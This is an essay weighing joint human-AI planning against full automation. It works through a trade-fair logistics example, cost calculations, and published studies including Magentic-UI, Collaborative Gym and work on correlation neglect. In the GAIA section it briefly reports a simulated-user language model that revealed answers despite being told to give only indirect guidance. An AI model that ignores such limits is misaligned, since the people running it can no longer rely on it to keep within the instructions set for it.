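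As models improve, *q* falls. If only 5% of plans are flawed and *f* stays at 0.4, review helps on balance only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about 2% of the sound plans. If 1% are flawed, the limit is about one in 250. People in the experiments rejected sound plans or saw errors in sound solutions far more often than that, though not every false alarm leads to a harmful edit. Better models probably also lower *f*, because the obvious flaws disappear first and the remaining ones are harder to find. A larger share of plans must then be flawed for review to help, while the actual share is falling. Both changes weaken the case for having people check every plan for mistakes.

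However, the rule covers any kind of flaw, including breaking a condition the person never stated. Plan A contains no mistake, but it breaks the manager's unstated 5% limit. She can find that problem far more easily than a gap in the logistics, because she knows her limit and the plan shows the figure. If she fixes 90% of such mismatches and spoils only 2% of the plans that suit her, checking does more good than harm once more than about 2% of plans break a condition she hasn't mentioned. Better planning alone won't remove these cases, so as models improve, she may do better to spend less time checking the logistics and more time checking whether the plan is the one she wants.

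The share of flawed plans also varies by type of plan. If the model gets 2% of its routine bookings wrong and 30% of its bookings with suppliers it knows nothing about, the manager should look closely at the unfamiliar suppliers and leave the routine bookings alone. When she checks a booking, she can lower *h* by raising a doubt before she changes anything. She could ask "How will we know on Sunday whether the truck has arrived?" and edit only if the answer is unsatisfactory. He et al. go further and suggest letting the agent run the whole plan in a simulation first, so that the person sees the result before deciding whether to step in. If the truck ran late in the simulation, she would see an empty stand, which is much easier to notice than a missing step.

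## Joint planning compared with full automation

A model that made no mistakes could still choose plan A for the trade-fair manager, the cheap truck that arrives late one time in ten, because nobody told it that she accepts at most 5%. Whether she should plan with the model or let it plan and act alone therefore depends on more than its error rate. The argument for planning together has five premises:

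1. The person knows something relevant that the model doesn't.
2. She can express it as a revision to the plan.
3. The model applies the revision.
4. She adds more to the plan than she spoils.
5. The gain is worth more than the time it takes.

The argument depends on all five. For example, if the manager knows her limit and states it clearly but the model ignores it, she has spent the time and still gets plan A.

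### Objections and replies

**What the person knows.** An assistant that has read the manager's e-mail and the records of her last ten trade fairs might know her limit on lateness better than she could state it. Some of what people now tell agents could also come from records. In Mozannar and colleagues' study of Magentic-UI, a participant wanted ticket prices for the Seattle aquarium, and the agent assumed that the participant didn't live in Washington State. A stored profile would have prevented that mistake.

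But records describe past occasions. If the firm's largest customer is visiting the stand this year, the manager may want a 2% limit on the chance of lateness, and she may realise this only when she sees a plan with a 4% chance. Even if a model correctly predicts from records that the finance department would approve $7,000 for air freight, it still needs the approval.

People may struggle to express what they want from a plan, and they often start with vague requests. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored the precision of people's requests to Claude on a five-point scale, and the most common score was 2. In 41% of the conversations, people got the lowest score for breaking up the work, meaning they asked for everything at once. Even someone who knows what she wants may not know which step to change. Zhang and colleagues' agents also learned little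 from asking simulated travellers direct questions.

Reacting to a draft plan seems easier than writing one from scratch. Seven of the 12 people in the Magentic-UI study edited plans, usually to add their own preferences, and one found this easier than starting from nothing. Their tasks were small, such as ordering a pizza, so this is weak evidence about plans with many connected steps.

Three of those 12 people complained that the system didn't take up their changes. One of them said it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Better models should follow revisions more reliably. People can also check whether the new plan contains their changes, but this takes time, and someone who skips the check may believe that a faulty plan now suits her.

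In the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, people who edited plans and checked actions showed no statistically significant improvement over full automation. But the requests in that experiment contained nearly everything that mattered, so people could help mainly by catching the assistant's errors. The manager is in a better position when she revises her own conditions, because she is much less likely to be wrong about wanting lateness below 5% than about how to get it there. She can still be wrong about what she wants, since Müller's radiotherapy physicians later preferred the staff's plans to their own more often than the reverse.

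Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model's draft breaks a condition the manager hasn't mentioned. She notices and states the condition 90% of the time, the model then applies it 90% of the time, and the corrected plan is worth $1,200 more to her, the difference in expected cost between plans A and C. Planning together then gains her 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $1,200, or about $292. Against that, she spends $50 of her time and has, say, a 2% chance of spoiling the plan at a cost of $2,400, an expected loss of $48. Her net gain is about $194. With the other figures unchanged, she would break even if the chance of a broken condition were about 10%.

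When a task is quick and the user can undo it, there is a strong case for full automation, where she skips the plan and corrects the result. When Magentic-UI succeeded on a set of web tasks, it took a median of 114 seconds, and its median plan had two steps, so reading the plan could take a good part of the time the task takes. A finished result is also easier to judge than a list of steps. But this case fails if the agent has already paid a nonrefundable deposit or spent six hours on the wrong question.

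How much an agent gains from a person's time also depends on the agent. *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how an agent's usefulness grows as the user puts in more effort, which includes answering its questions and working out what it is doing. For example, one agent might succeed 60% of the time alone and 65% after half an hour of help, while another succeeds 50% alone and 85% with the same help. The first would score higher in a test without people, but someone with half an hour to help would do better planning with the second. In case studies and simulations, Shen and colleagues found that leading agents often did poorly over several turns in realistic settings. They think agents lack the ability to keep people engaged and help them understand the work.

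### Magentic-UI and its simulated helpers

In Magentic-UI, a plan is a list of steps in ordinary language, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. If the user asks for a table of recent papers on computer use, the web agent finds the papers in step 1 and the coding agent writes the file in step 2. The user can edit a step, type a comment or ask for a different plan. The lead agent then writes an updated plan, and this continues until she accepts one. If the lead agent decides to re-plan during the work, it needs her approval again. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as computer programs, which can express more, but most users would find them harder to read.

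They give two other reasons for planning together, besides clearing up misunderstandings and using what the user knows about how to do the task. The user may be a better planner than the agent in some fields, and she can watch the plan's execution less closely once she has agreed to it. Her advantage as a planner is the benefit most likely to disappear as models improve.

Mozannar and colleagues tested how much agents benefit from a user's help on GAIA, a set of questions that each have one checkable answer and require web searches, files or code. One question asks what the check digit would be if the database number for an order of fungi were an ISBN. Agents powered by GPT-4o attempted 162 questions, first alone and then with a simulated user. The simulated user was a language model without tools that commented on the plan, responded to requests for help, and gave its own answer if the agents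 produced none.

| Simulated user | Advantage over the agents | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.3% |
| o4-mini | A stronger model | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o | Had a human-written plan for solving each question | 51.9% |

The user with the solution plans raised the score by about 35 questions, but it supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the questions, or about 29 of them. If most of these answers were right, most of the improvement came from them rather than from better plans. The solution plans often contained the answer, so the researchers told this user to give only indirect guidance. It still gave the answer away in 6% of the questions that the agents answered themselves.

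With o4-mini as the user, the agents asked for help on only about seven questions but solved about 20 more than they did alone. The rest of the gain must have come from comments on the plan or from answers at the end. It is simpler to run the agents themselves on o4-mini. Magentic-UI scored 42.5% that way on GAIA's test set, without help from a user. The comparison is rough because the test questions are different, but giving the agents a stronger model seems to have helped about as much as having that model advise them. By July 2025, the best autonomous system on GAIA's leaderboard scored 80%.

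Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in whenever they like. But real people also make bad edits, take time to make them, and seldom have a worked solution to consult, so the true value could be lower. The experiment also doesn't test much of the case for joint planning, because a question about a check digit doesn't involve a person's preferences or risk limits.

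### Collaborative Gym

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) included private preferences. It used a shared workspace where a person and an agent could both act at any time on three tasks: planning a trip, writing a paper's related-work section, and analysing a table of data. For comparison, a fully autonomous agent received only the person's first request.

They recruited 99 people who had relevant expertise or a practical need for the work, and recorded 50 sessions for each task. The agents ran on GPT-4o. Afterwards, each person compared the joint result with the autonomous agent's.

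| Task | Preferred the joint result | 95% interval | Satisfaction with the collaboration (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 76–96% | 3.78 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 62–86% | 4.06 |
| Related work | 66% | 53–79% | 3.06 |

These large margins are among the best direct evidence for working jointly with an agent. But the judges had helped make the joint result themselves, and people tend to like what they helped to make. They had also given their agent information that the autonomous agent didn't have. That is how joint planning is supposed to help, but a longer first request or one round of corrections to the finished trip might have closed part of the gap, and nobody tested either.

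People who know a subject well don't necessarily enjoy collaborating with the agent more. In the related-work task, these users had firm views on how to organise the papers and often had to direct the agent step by step. Satisfaction was highest in data analysis, where the agent wrote and ran most of the code while people asked new questions.

Shao, Samuel and colleagues also ran about 100 cases of each task with a simulated user, a language model that knew hidden facts about what the person wanted. The teams produced better results than full automation on the tasks they finished, but they often finished fewer tasks. Multiplying the share of finished tasks by their average quality combines the two measures, counting each unfinished task as zero. The table gives the result for their best joint design, in which the agent first decides whether to act, send a message or wait. Scores are out of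 100.

| Model | Travel, alone | Travel, joint | Related work, alone | Related work, joint | Data, alone | Data, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52 | 49 | 56 | 64 | 40 | 39 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 60 | 60 | 54 | 57 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 64 | 60 | 66 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 | 50 | 70 | 67 | 30 | 30 |

If an unfinished trip counts as worthless, joint work is ahead in five of the 12 comparisons, behind in five and level in two. That scoring may be too harsh, but a traveller left without an itinerary would probably agree with it. The real users finished every task because they kept going until they had a result, which suggests that part of the benefit came from their persistence.

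The agents collaborated poorly. Communication failures occurred in 65% of the sessions with real people, such as agents working without reporting progress. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by repeating a question the person had already answered. The models all date from 2024. Newer ones probably communicate better, but they are also better at working alone.

### When a second opinion adds nothing

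Research on people who use AI advice to make decisions has given less encouraging results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, October 2024) reviewed 106 experiments. MIT Sloan's summary of the review, *Humans and AI* (2024), reports that people and AI together often did worse on decision tasks than the better of the two working alone, while creative tasks looked more promising. The teams did usually beat people without AI, according to *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox*. Experiments since then haven't clearly reversed these findings. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) describes disappointing results from giving AI to fact-checkers and radiologists.

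The review compares a human-AI team with whichever member does better alone, but choosing between joint planning and full automation only requires comparing the team with the AI. If a person is right 80% of the time, an AI 60% and the two together 75%, the team does worse than the person but better than the AI. The researchers have also responded to pessimistic readings of the review. In an MIT Sloan article, one of them notes that generative AI allows a cycle of drafting and reworking, and co-author Thomas Malone says that giving up on collaboration would be the wrong lesson. Joint planning combines creation and decision tasks, since the manager reworks a draft and also chooses between plans.

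A group at MIT has since proposed an explanation for the mixed results, announced on 30 November 2026 in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026). It develops a theory from *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI's advice helps only to the extent that it rests on evidence the person doesn't already have. Suppose the manager thinks plan C is safe because she read the rental firm's advertisement, and the model recommends plan C after reading the same advertisement. Its agreement gives her no new evidence, but she may take it as confirmation, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

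Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, put this into a model of yes-or-no questions. Let *H* be the strength of the person's evidence, *A* the strength of the AI's, and *λ* the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The person alone is right with probability Φ(√(*H*/2)), and the AI alone with probability Φ(√(*A*/2)). If the person trusts the AI fully and treats all its evidence as new, the two together are right with probability

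Φ( (*H* + *A*) / √(2(*H* + *A* + 2*λA*)) ).

The term 2*λA* is the penalty for counting the shared evidence twice. With *H* = 1 and *A* = 0.5, the person alone is right 76.0% of the time and the AI alone 69.1%.

| Share of the AI's evidence the person already has | Accuracy together |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80.7% |
| 30% | 78.5% |
| 75% | 76.0% |
| 90% | 75.3% |

Here the AI's advice starts to hurt once the overlap passes 75%, though the loss is less than a percentage point. Someone who allowed for the overlap would never do worse than she would alone, and she would do strictly better than the AI alone unless its evidence included all of hers. This is the mathematical form of the premise about private knowledge.

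Kong and colleagues analysed an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. But workers using GPT-4o reached 85.1%, less than the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. Workers using a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 79.5%, about the same as the 78.7% that model scored alone.

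The overlap in this experiment was small, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so double counting can't have done much harm. The workers' main mistake was giving the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. When they and GPT-4o disagreed, they went with GPT-4o 70% of the time, and a rule that did so 92% of the time would have raised their accuracy to 87.7%. The experiment mostly shows people distrusting a model that was more accurate than they were. The danger that the announcement stresses, an AI that repeats what people already believe, comes mainly from the theory.

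By contrast, people in He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment trusted the AI's plans almost regardless of quality. The question-answering workers had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the plan readers had nothing of their own to compare with the plan. The manager could therefore write down her limits, and perhaps a rough plan, before she reads the model's draft.

Kong and colleagues recommend withholding the AI's advice when the AI is too weak, sharing it when the AI is moderately capable, and automating once the AI is strong enough. They warn against applying this to high-stakes work without further testing. The recommendation also applies only to questions with a right answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. Being better at physics would not help GPT-4o work out that the manager can accept a 5% chance of an empty stand.

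### What people do with a model's work

Shao, Zhao and colleagues studied how people use AI outside an experiment. Anthropic sampled 249,834 conversations from its Claude chat service between 25 April and 9 May 2026, and its software labelled and grouped them so that the researchers never saw individual chats. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of the conversations, while the AI worked with little or no human input in 18%.

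The researchers sorted tasks into four levels of stakes by whether the user could undo a mistake, which outsiders would see it, and how much harm it could do. Of the tasks they could rate, 56% were in the top two levels. People used the AI's output unchanged in 21% of conversations at the lowest level and 13% at the highest. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns at the lowest level and 12.4 at the highest.

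People gave the AI the most freedom in making presentations, where it worked largely alone in 59% of conversations, and in converting documents between formats (53%). Users can see mistakes in these tasks and fix them easily. About half of all conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding, and in 79% of those the user tried to recover.

These figures fit the view that people supervise more when more is at stake, but a language model assigned the labels. The researchers refined its instructions until it agreed with them on ten sample conversations for each label, a small test. The data also exclude Anthropic's agent products, so they don't show how often people edit an agent's plan, interrupt it or let it act without approval. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can keep working without the user deciding what to do with each answer.

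Smaller studies provide a little evidence. In Collaborative Gym, 21% to 32% of people's actions were direct work on the itinerary, text or code, and most of the rest were messages. In the Magentic-UI study, six of the 12 participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted to approve payments, and two wanted more approvals than were strictly needed. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan after asking for the change themselves. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

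People also use different arrangements for different work. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), one programmer describes collaborating more closely when the code is unfamiliar or the requirements are vague. The agent summarises the code, the two refine the task together, and the programmer then gives the agent a plan to carry out. This is the opposite of supervising only familiar work, and it makes sense if the programmer learns enough from the early collaboration to judge the plan. *Kolab* (2026), which records professionals working with agents, also finds that they vary in when and how they involve the agent.

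### What changes as models improve

By reading a draft, the manager may catch a mistake or notice that the plan breaks a condition she never mentioned. Suppose 30% of drafts contain a mistake, she fixes 40% of them, and each fix is worth $2,400, as the missing Sunday check was. Catching mistakes is then worth $288 per plan, compared with about $292 for catching broken conditions in the earlier calculation. If a better model makes mistakes in only 3% of drafts, the value of catching mistakes falls to $29, while the value of catching broken conditions doesn't change.

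A better model may also guess unstated conditions more accurately, ask about them at the right moment, or remember them from last year. This would reduce the 30% chance of a broken condition that the calculation assumes. So the value of supplying preferences and risk limits should also fall as models improve, but more slowly than the value of correcting errors, especially for unusual occasions and for people the model has little information about.

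Authority, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the model can predict, but the manager can grant it in advance. She could set a standing limit of 5% on lateness, a $6,000 cap and a $200 margin for replacements, and review them once a year. If she spends an hour on these rules, that is six minutes per fair across ten fairs. The agent could then run most fairs alone and come back to her when no plan fits the rules. With a capable model, joint planning may therefore move from individual plans to the rules that govern many plans. But rules go out of date, and an agent following last year's limit won't account for this year's important customer unless somebody tells it.

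People still seem to have plenty to do on long tasks, even at OpenAI, which has some of the strongest models and users who know them well. Help Net Security reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that more than half of the company's successful four-to-eight-hour research tasks had needed human intervention. The figure doesn't separate correcting errors from choosing a direction, and only the corrections should become rarer as models improve. It also counts interventions during the work, so it doesn't show whether more planning beforehand would have prevented them.

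### Choosing by task

Whether a person should plan with the model depends on the stakes, whether she can undo a mistake, and what she knows that the model doesn't. The stakes alone aren't enough to decide, because someone with much to lose but nothing to add can't improve the plan by editing it, and may make it worse.

| Task | Can she undo a mistake? | Stakes | What she knows that the model doesn't | Sensible arrangement |
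|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting a document to another format | Yes | Low | Almost nothing | Full automation, then a look at the result |
| Drafting a holiday itinerary | Yes, until she books | Moderate | Her tastes, many of them still unformed | Several quick drafts for her to react to |
| Fixing a bug in a program with good tests | Yes | Moderate | Perhaps the intended behaviour | Full automation, with a question if the intention is unclear |
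| Getting equipment to the trade fair | Partly | $40,000 if late | Her risk limit, this year's circumstances, who can approve spending | Joint planning, with approval before payments |
| Filing a legal claim without legal training | Often not | High | The facts and the outcome she wants | She supplies both, and a lawyer checks the plan |

In the legal case, the model needs the client's facts and goals, but her review of the legal steps adds little, so joint planning with her is necessary but not enough. Shao, Zhao and colleagues found that 24% of the conversations about legal and financial matters were at the highest level of stakes, so this situation isn't rare.

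One plan can also contain several of these tasks. Comparing truck prices is harmless, reserving a rental that the firm can cancel is nearly harmless, and paying a nonrefundable deposit isn't. Magentic-UI has developers classify each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. It asks the user before an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and doesn't ask before one that never is, such as scrolling a page. For actions that are sometimes irreversible, such as clicking a button, a separate language model decides whether to ask. The manager could plan the conditions with the model, let it search and compare alone, and approve the deposit herself.
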